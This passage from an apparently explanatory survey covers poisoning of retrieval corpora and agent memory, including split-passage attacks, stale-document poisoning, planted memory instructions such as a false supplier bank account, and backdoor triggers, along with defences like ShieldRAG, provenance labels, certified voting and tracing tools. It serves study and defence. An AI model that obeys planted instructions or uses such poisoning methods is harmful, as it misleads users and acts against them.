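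These counts come from string matching, which treats any reply containing the attacker's answer as a success, even if the reply rejects it. GPT-4o-mini classified 59 of the 100 replies from the five-passage test as endorsing the claim and was uncertain about 25. The attack clearly worked, but 92% probably overstates how often it misled the model.

### What a single success rate hides

Dahal and Xiong argue that stopping an attack does not necessarily protect the user. A defence may replace the attacker's answer with a different wrong answer or with no answer. In an invented example, two defences each have an attack success rate of 10%.

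| Outcome for 100 poisoned questions | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80 | 25 |
| Attacker's answer | 10 | 10 |
| Another wrong answer | 5 | 15 |
| No answer | 5 | 50 |

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like Defence B. With one poisoned document per question, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer to 22% of questions from Natural Questions and the correct answer to 61%. InstructRAG, a defence that has the model explain which documents are useful, reduced both figures to 12%. Its accuracy was only 26% even without poison, so the defence itself caused most of the drop in correct answers.

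A defence can also introduce the attacker's claim into answers that did not contain it before. To detect this, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to each query, one for each combination of with or without poison and with or without the defence. In one test, they used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then compares the rest with the model's knowledge. Measured by string matching, the defence removed the attacker's claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100.

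The researchers read all 40 of those pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions, because in the other 14 the model mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11 under the judge model's scoring, the best result of any defence in the test, although it had seemed useless under the other scoring method. Its effect on ordinary questions remains unclear, because the judge model could not classify 147 of 200 answers to unpoisoned HotpotQA questions as correct or incorrect.

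Telling Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased its endorsements of the attacker's claim from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. A detector that looked for an unusual gap between retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when each query had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five. The five planted passages filled every retrieved place, so none of them stood out.

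*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested two models on questions they could already answer. Misleading passages led them to give wrong answers and express more confidence in them, even when only some of the passages were misleading.

### A false answer that no passage states

In the PoisonedRAG tests, a single passage usually contained everything the attack needed. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spreads a false conclusion over two passages. Neither passage states the conclusion, and each looks harmless when a filter checks it separately. The generator reaches the false answer by combining them.

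InceptionRAG succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 88% of questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO when two of the ten retrieved passages were planted. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two passages, succeeded on 32%, 76% and 51%. One of the filters tested examines the model's attention for signs that a few passages dominate the answer. InceptionRAG still succeeded 72% of the time against this filter on Natural Questions, compared with 17% for PoisonedRAG.

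The high rates depend on feedback from the system. The attacker could revise the text after a failure and make up to 25 attempts per question. On the first attempt alone, success fell to 50%, 65% and 22%, below PoisonedRAG's rates on two of the three datasets. An attacker who can't query the system repeatedly would therefore have much less reason to split the claim.

Dahal and Xiong had far less success with a similar idea. They planted a passage meant to work only in combination with a genuine one already in the corpus. The attacker's claim appeared for 27 of 311 questions, and only seven of those answers needed both passages. One difference is that the InceptionRAG attacker writes both passages and can make sure they are retrieved together. In Dahal and Xiong's test, the retriever found both passages for only 149 questions.

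If one passage is enough to produce the false answer, a filter must remove every planted copy. When the attack needs two different passages, removing either one stops it, but each looks less suspicious on its own. Another defence is to have the generator answer from each passage separately, so that it cannot combine them. InceptionRAG reports that this lowered the attack's success rate but markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where correct answers also depend on combining passages.

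### Newer models and models that reason

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting false passages. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one passage per question and compared several kinds of false text. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three datasets, using only questions that the system answered correctly without the planted passage.

| Model | False claim alone | Claim that also denies the correct answer | Claim that the correct answer is out of date | Planted instruction |
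|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 90% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 40% | 79% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on every kind of text, but only slightly better on claims of an update. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, was the hardest to mislead with three of the four kinds. Claims of newer information may be especially persuasive because retrieval is partly meant to provide such information, and the model's own knowledge can't rule them out. The study used string matching to identify successful attacks, so it may have counted some replies that mentioned the false claim and rejected it.

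A capable model can resist these attacks much better when the system makes it use what it already knows. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested AstuteRAG, a defence that has the model weigh the retrieved passages against its own knowledge before answering. Across all attacks and datasets, attack success rates against GPT-5.2 fell from 40–99% to 4–12%. Against the smaller GPT-5-mini, they were still 31–77%.

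Reasoning before answering does not reliably fix the problem either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. All four gave more weight to a source when it described a plausible method. Reasoning strengthened this preference in three models and slightly weakened it in Claude Haiku 4.5. With reasoning on or off, every model gave almost the same weight to sources with valid statistics as to sources with mathematically impossible ones.

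The InceptionRAG attack succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Natural Questions and 46% against Llama-2-7B, which suggests that better reasoning can help an attacker, although the two models differ in much more than size. When Dahal and Xiong replaced their 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the number of attacks that truly needed both passages fell from seven to none.

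### Questions whose answers have changed

Jeripity Venkata's results show that obscure facts are easier to overturn than famous ones. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is disputed predicts a model's response better than the fact's popularity does. Passages were less likely to change a model's answer about changeable facts than about stable ones.

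Genuine documents can mislead a model once they are out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. They gave models the outdated documents with questions the models had answered correctly without them. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

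With that instruction, medicine was the most vulnerable field, with rates as high as 91%, while rates for software questions ranged from 17% to 35%. Larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Nobody had planted these documents, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by putting an old guideline back into an index, without writing anything false.

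Dates alone helped the models only a little. But once the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. This works only if the operator has reliable records of when each document expired, and few collections of web pages include them.

### ShieldRAG

ShieldRAG, the defence proposed by Wei and colleagues, tests each possible answer against new evidence:

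1. It drops retrieved documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The model answers the question from each remaining document separately.
3. The system searches again for evidence about each of these answers, excluding the documents that produced them.
4. The model discards unsupported or conflicting claims from the new documents.
5. It writes down what it already knows about the question and combines this with the remaining evidence to answer.

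The researchers tested it with a mix of poison from three attacks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with the share of correct answers first and the share of answers the attacker wanted second.

| Poisoned documents per question | No defence | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% correct | 76% correct | 87% correct |
| 1 | 61% / 22% | 78% / 3% | 84% / 3% |
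| 3 | 47% / 41% | 76% / 7% | 85% / 5% |
| 5 | 30% / 64% | 68% / 13% | 77% / 5% |

ShieldRAG's main drawback is that it is slow. It calls the language model about nine times per question and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as an undefended system. When no passages were poisoned, accuracy usually held steady or improved, but with one combination of model and retriever it fell from 79% to 70%.

The second search can return planted documents that did not appear in the first. With five poisoned documents per question, the new evidence included at least one for 58% of the questions. Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the word-overlap limits and could rewrite documents up to ten times to fit within them. On HotpotQA, this raised the attack success rate from 20% to 27%. They did not test an attacker who could see the final answers and use them to revise the poison, as the InceptionRAG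 attacker does.

The model could also answer most of the test questions without help. With no retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions set correctly, compared with 77% for ShieldRAG under the heaviest attack, so switching retrieval off would have been the better defence there. A model answering questions about a company's internal files would have little knowledge of its own to check against, and the second search might find no other document on the subject.

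## Poisoning the memory of an agent

An assistant with long-term memory writes its own entries and often rewords what it records, whereas text in a document index normally stays as its author wrote it. An outsider usually can't write to the assistant's memory directly, so they have to plant a document that leads the assistant to record a false entry (inclusion). For the attack to work, the assistant must then recall the entry in a later conversation (attribution) and act on it (realisation).

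*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the part of the system that writes memories may summarise or compress what it reads, so an attack can work if its meaning survives, even if its wording does not. Rewording can also hide where a claim came from. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that leads an assistant to remember that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. When the user later asks for shopping advice, the assistant sees the preference but not the page it came from.

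Early research assumed that attackers could write directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues made this assumption and optimised a trigger that, when included in a request, made the agent retrieve the attacker's entries. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives the attack's success rate as at least 80% with a poison rate under 0.1%. That success rate covers only the retrieval and use of entries already in memory. A 2025 attack called MINJA needed no direct access, because the attacker sent the agent queries that led it to store misleading records. Its developers reported that agents stored the records over 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that they tested the attack largely in idealised settings.

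### Getting the assistant to write the entry

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three stages for an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. They tested two ways of writing memories. In one, the model that talks to the user also saves them with a tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the user's question and the assistant's reply and decides what to keep. The manager never sees the document, so poison can reach it only through the reply.

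The researchers used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, and in the other 200 it was an instruction about an agent's work, such as where to upload exported files. They used a language model to search for one form of attack that would work across many documents. The table shows how often the system stored a memory with the intended meaning.

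| Model | Preference, saved by the model | Preference, saved by a manager | Work instruction, saved by the model | Work instruction, saved by a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
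| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

A separate manager lowered every rate, since the attack then had to get past two models. In a smaller test across all six assistants, the rate varied with the choice of manager, from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager the researchers used for the table.

The software around a model can matter more than the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated three companies' setups, including their instructions, memory tools and ways of presenting uploaded files, and swapped them between models. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of tests in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 36% in its own setup to 77% in the GPT-style one, so its low rates in the table are partly due to its own setup. The researchers relied partly on leaked prompts, and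 the real products may differ. On the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 attacks worked, but the team had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

### Multiplying the three rates

To test recall and use, the researchers put the false memory among genuine ones and started a new conversation. In half the tests, the conversation was on a related topic. A retrieval model read the stored memories and chose the relevant ones. The end-to-end success rate is then

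injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

where the last two rates count only memories that passed the stage before. For GPT-5.5, false preferences and related conversations, this gives

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 ≈ 0.58

GPT-5.5 stored the memory in all 100 tests. The system retrieved it in 95 of them, and it influenced the answer in 58.

The next table converts the published rates for related conversations into counts out of 100 tests. The study gives no end-to-end rates for DeepSeek.

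| Model | Preference stored | Recalled | Used | Work instruction stored | Recalled | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 90 | 41 | 81 | 73 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 95 | 58 | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 63 | 52 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 89 | 74 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99 | 94 | 69 | 83 | 81 | 66 |

Attacks that planted preferences failed most often at the last stage, when the agent had to act on the memory, in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks that planted work instructions failed most often at the first stage, storage, in all five models. An agent that has stored and recalled a false instruction usually follows it, perhaps because it looks like an ordinary requirement of the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception. It almost never stored such instructions, but when the researchers placed them directly in its memory, it followed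 60% of them on related tasks.

On unrelated topics, more false instructions were usually lost at recall than at any other stage. GPT-5.5 stored 85 of 100 false work instructions, but the retrieval model picked only 17 of them for unrelated tasks, and the agent followed two. A top-k embedding search was much less selective. It included the false work instruction in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, even when it returned only five of 40 to 60 memories.

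Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that embedding search would raise Gemini's end-to-end rate on unrelated tasks from 5% to 27.5%. This estimate is probably too high, because they took the usage rate from the retrieval model's tests, where it is based on only 12 memories that the model had already classified as relevant. When they gave Gemini every stored memory, the end-to-end rate was 7%.

### One attack or the best of several

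These end-to-end rates come from one fixed attack. The study also reports an injection rate for a family of attacks, which counts a memory as stored if at least one version worked. This rate can't be lower than any single version's, because it includes every version's successes. For Gemini and work instructions on related tasks, moving from the fixed attack to the family raised the injection rate from 65% to 76% and the end-to-end rate from 60% to 70%. But storing more memories doesn't always help the attacker. For preferences, Gemini stored 97 memories instead of 92, and the end-to-end rate stayed at 74%.

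The fixed-attack rate is the better guide to how many people one poisoned web page would affect, since they all receive the same version. The best-of-several rate is more useful to a developer worried about an attacker sending one person several different documents. It is still only a rough guide, because the researchers tried each version in a separate conversation, and once an assistant has detected one attempt, the next may be less likely to succeed.

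### Memories that accumulate

*MemoryDojo* followed agents through many tasks after a single poisoned tool result. In the main tests, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of 3 to 35 sessions with one of five memory systems.

| Memory system | Series that stored the poison | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks with the attacker's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% |
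| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often dropped the planted instruction. Graphiti kept the whole text, but its search returns short facts that may omit the instruction. In all five systems, some of the recalled poison came from entries the agent wrote after recalling the original entry. This happened in about 40% of the tasks where A-MEM recalled poison, so deleting the original entry might not remove all the poison.

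A long history of harmless conversations made recall much less likely. After about 50 of them, Letta recalled optimised poison in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and the attacker's behaviour never appeared. Memora showed the behaviour in 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of the series of tasks, so a low rate per task can still mean a high chance that the user is eventually affected.

### Screening what goes in

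*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they apply when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before it acts. The write-time defence with the least overhead is an instruction not to save anything solely on the basis of a document. Pulipaka and colleagues had a program refine such an instruction against their attack. The refined instruction cut the injection rate for false preferences from 99.8% to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6. When they adapted the attack to the defence, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. The instruction did little harm to normal use, since every model still saved a memory in response to at least 98% of direct requests.

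Another approach is to check an entry's source and content before admitting it to memory. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), such a check cut injection success from 62–64% to 3%. The check relied partly on whether the entry read like an instruction, and that test wouldn't help against a false claim that isn't phrased as one.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested that case with ordinary sentences stating wrong facts about the user. A four-stage screen that caught 83% of hidden instructions rejected none of 360 false memories. The false memories made up 1.2% of the collection and reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%. Better screening is unlikely to solve this, because a program that reads only the text cannot check facts about the user, such as how many playlists they have.

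### Ranking memories by source

A system can instead record where each memory came from and rank trusted sources higher. Karunanidhi's system added a trust score to each memory's similarity score. At the original setting, trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false memories gained 0.32 in similarity by using the question's wording, so the defence had no measurable effect.

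Karunanidhi then gave trust more weight. An untrusted memory now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted memory, an untrusted one had to be more similar by about 0.54 (0.245/0.45) on a scale from 0 to 1. This stopped most of the poison, and accuracy rose from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of them across 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

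An agent can also easily lose the record of where a memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can summarise a web page into a note that no longer shows its origin. The paper proposes setting a limit on each entry's authority when the agent first writes it and applying the same limit to any summary of that entry.

### Labels, confirmation and expiry

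*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested several of these defences together on a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions. Each model faced 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and later received requests that depended on them. In one version, the model saw a label on each memory showing its source and whether to trust it. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't start an action until the user confirmed it. The table gives attack success rates with a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten.

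| Model | No defence | Labels only | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but they had little effect on Llama. Enforcement works for any model as long as the user pays attention. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, the rate for Llama rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and fixed, so a determined attacker might do better, especially at writing a request that a real person would approve.

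With no attacker, the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without consulting the user fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The workload had 105 requests and 15 genuine facts from outside sources, and the assistant had to ask the user to supply or confirm each fact the first time an action depended on it. The number of consultations therefore grows with the number of outside facts rather than the number of requests. These results assume that the user always knows the right answer, which a real user may not.

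With careful models, labels without enforcement were more annoying for the user. The system regularly merged memories on the same topic and gave the merged memory the lowest trust level among them, so the user's own answers became untrusted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consulted the user 130 times, 55 of them about something the user had already told it. Enforcement avoided this by keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate.

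Untrusted memories also expired after 20 sessions, which limited how long poisoned entries could lie dormant but deleted useful facts too. With enforcement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini and Llama lacked a needed detail in 1–4% of requests. Without the defence, they lacked none.

Motwani also tried deleting everything that came from the malicious documents. Without source records, 67–93% of the planted items each model had saved remained after the deletion, compared with none when source records were kept. Motwani didn't count how many genuine memories were deleted. Some losses are likely because the system labelled memories by session, so a true fact saved in the same session as a malicious document would also be deleted.

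## Bounding the effect of poison and tracing it to its source

Filters, detectors and confirmation requests all let some poison through. A developer can limit the effect of undetected poison, or trace a bad result to the data that caused it and remove that data.

### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a limit on what a given number of poisoned examples can do to an image classifier, whatever those examples contain. Their method has three steps:

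1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding poison cannot move clean examples between groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models vote on each new image, and the label with the most votes wins.

A poisoned example lands in one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 for "stop" over "speed limit" on a road sign. Each poisoned example can at most switch one vote, which narrows the gap of 26 by two. Twelve switches leave "stop" ahead by 26 to 24, and a thirteenth makes it 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of whichever label comes first in a fixed list. If that is "stop", 13 poisoned examples cannot change the result. If it is "speed limit", the guarantee covers only 12. In general, the number covered is

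ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The same limit applies to clean examples that an attacker deletes. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one group and may put the new version in another. The 38 to 12 vote is therefore safe against six edited examples. Even if all 50 models agreed, the guarantee could not exceed 25 added or deleted examples. The proof also requires repeatable training, so the developer has to sort each group's data and fix the random seeds.

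Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which lowers its accuracy. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or delete while half of the test images provably keep their correct answers.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
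| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Using more models raises the maximum possible guarantee, but on the harder tasks the models became so inaccurate that the actual guarantee shrank. For comparison, in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, a single network trained on all the photographs was about 93% accurate, though it also had a stronger design.

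*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

### The cost for a language model

Guaranteeing protection against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in earlier pretraining experiments would take at least 500 models, even if they always agreed. A developer with 15 trillion tokens could give each model 30 billion, enough for about 1.5 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among such small models would not match one large model trained on all the data, and each reply would require running all 500. In the conjecture's terms, N/n is small because a highly capable language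 model needs so much text.

Voting is also hard to apply to free text, because two correct answers may share few words. Partitioning looks more practical for fine-tuning, where a developer could start every model from the same pretrained model. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, since poison in the pretrained model could affect every vote.

Levine and Feizi tested a similar arrangement that assumes the images are clean and attackers can change only their labels. Each model was trained on all the images but only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels.

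### One answer per passage

The idea takes much less computation with retrieval, because the operator can divide up the retrieved passages instead of the training data and use one model for all the votes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called RobustRAG. In its standard form, the model answers the question from each of ten passages separately, so one planted passage can spoil only one answer.

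The system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For short-answer questions, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those with low counts. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. If seven answers mention "Everest" and only the answer from the planted passage mentions "Fuji", the program drops "Fuji" because its count is one.

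For longer text, RobustRAG can combine the runs token by token. It adds up the probabilities that the runs give each next token and usually picks the token with the highest total. A single run can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the top two totals are close, the system can instead use the token that the model would have chosen without retrieval.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, using the keyword method for everything except multiple choice. The last column is a proven lower bound on the system's score when an attacker controls one passage in ten.

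| Task | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, scored out of 100 | 20 | 72 | 62 | 46 |

RobustRAG changed accuracy on questions little. The largest loss on any question set was 7 percentage points, for Mistral-7B with the token method. Giving the model three passages at a time removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. Losses were larger for long answers, reaching 15 points for biographies. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

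The system did better against actual attacks than its guarantee required. With one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 37–100% of tests without the defence and in at most 15% with it.

The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted, the number PoisonedRAG plants for each question. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control that many top results in a web search. Their argument is weaker for a company's own files, where few genuine documents may cover a subject. RobustRAG suits questions that one passage can answer, and the researchers suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones.

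Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the correct answer. The 34% therefore applies to a test set, and an operator cannot use the calculation to tell which live answers are safe.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

If a false answer gets through, the operator needs to find the documents that caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool that traces these documents starting from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It needs access to the database but not to the internals of the retriever or the language model.

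RAGOrigin first ranks the texts in the database by similarity to the question and gives them to the model five at a time. It stops once half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if five planted texts fill the first group, it stops after the second, with ten candidates. Looking beyond the top five matters because a planted text in seventh place would move up once the operator deleted those above it.

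The tool then gives each candidate three scores:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's;
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading it;
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading it and the question.

It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the candidates into two clusters. It treats the higher-scoring cluster as poison.

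In the main tests, which covered nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidate texts and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged texts cut attack success rates from 69–100% to 0–1%. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. An earlier tool, RAGForensics, uses a language model to pick out the poisoned texts, and instructions inside some of those texts misled the model. After RAGForensics had cleaned the Natural Questions database, the Phantom attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

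Attackers who knew how RAGOrigin worked did hardly any better. Some added legitimate text to the poison, and others added strings optimised to lower two of the three scores. RAGOrigin's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97% or higher.

Clustering always produces two groups, so the tool will flag some documents even when nobody has planted any. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without retrieval. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without poisoning. It would not distinguish a planted document from a legitimate one that is out of date.

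The larger weakness is the dependence on user reports. A user who believes a false answer will not report it, and an attacker can report a correct answer as wrong to get honest documents deleted. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify the results. They did not test multi-turn conversations or poison meant to cause general damage instead of a particular answer.

### Finding the target before the model answers

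*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that runs before the model answers and needs no report. It requires the question, the retrieved documents and a model whose gradients the operator can compute, which excludes most commercial models.

TRACE measures how strongly each token in a document affects the model's probability of writing a fixed phrase that introduces an answer:

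influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here y is the fixed phrase, the gradient is with respect to the embedding of token xᵢ, and the double bars mean the gradient's length. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document. It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps a phrase only if it recurs in several of the documents, typically three or four of the five.

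In the second phase, TRACE puts each surviving phrase in place of y and measures influence again. If the same influential words still recur across documents, TRACE raises an alarm and reports them as the likely target answer.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG with five planted documents per question. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six models. The words it identified shared at least one token with the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and at least 70% of the time on HotpotQA. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks, averaged over three models, with false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

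That false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of 100,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would catch about 88 of them and raise about 13,000 false alarms. The researchers recommend using TRACE as a first screen before a closer check.

TRACE looks for agreement between documents, but clean documents often agree too. In 17 sets of clean documents where at least three supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. A single planted document can escape detection because no other document repeats its claim, and Chen and colleagues exclude such attacks from what TRACE can handle. They argue that sparse poison is also less effective, but Qian's one-document attack changed more than half of the answers in its main test.

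### Why training data is harder to trace

The exact way to find out whether some training examples caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them. But retraining a large language model even once is very expensive, and there are far too many possible sets of suspect examples to test them all.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining the model, but they can be badly wrong when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared the estimates with actual retraining on five datasets of images, text and sound. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, standard influence functions usually underestimated the effect.

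The standard method assumes that the curvature of the training loss stays the same when an example is removed. If one example does most of the work of holding the model in place in some direction, removing it lets the model move much further than the estimate predicts. For the simple classifiers in their study, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this with

rescaled influence = standard influence / (1 − h)

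where h, the example's leverage, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the curvature depends on that example. With h = 0.1 the correction is about 11%, while with h = 0.8 the true effect is about five times the standard estimate.

They also added a mislabelled test image to the training data of a classifier that separates cars from trucks. The standard estimate of the poison's effect was much too small, while the rescaled estimate was close. An example with a rare trigger may also have high leverage, because few other examples constrain what the model does with that trigger. But the experiments covered only logistic regression with at most a few thousand parameters, so they do not show that rescaling works for language models.

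A better estimate of each example's effect would still not solve the problem of many small contributions. If 250 documents jointly teach a backdoor, removing any one may change almost nothing, so each looks harmless when tested alone. Phantom Transfer spreads a preference across thousands of answers, so there may be no individual bad example to find. Tracing is much easier once someone knows the trigger string, because a text search can then find the documents that contain it.

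### Testing a model for an unknown trigger

A developer who cannot find the poison can test the finished model instead, but ordinary tests provide little reassurance about a backdoor. The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored, for example, behaved normally on 300 ordinary requests. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 1%. That bound does not apply to requests that contain the trigger.

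More random testing increases the chance of finding a rare trigger only slowly. If a trigger occurs in one request per million, 10,000 random requests have about a 1% chance of including it. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take over 30 years.

An auditor can narrow the search by guessing the harmful behaviour and using gradients to look for inputs that make it more likely. A successful search proves that a dangerous input exists, but not that someone planted it, because unpoisoned models also misbehave on some strange inputs. A failed search rules out only the behaviours and kinds of trigger that the auditor tried. The political loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model depended on the user's views, so no fixed string would have fully represented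 it.

Asking the model direct questions, as in the Phantom Transfer study, is a simpler audit, but it was less reliable against backdoors and had a 30% false-alarm rate. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct, even if the audit caught every poisoned model.

### A proof with strong assumptions

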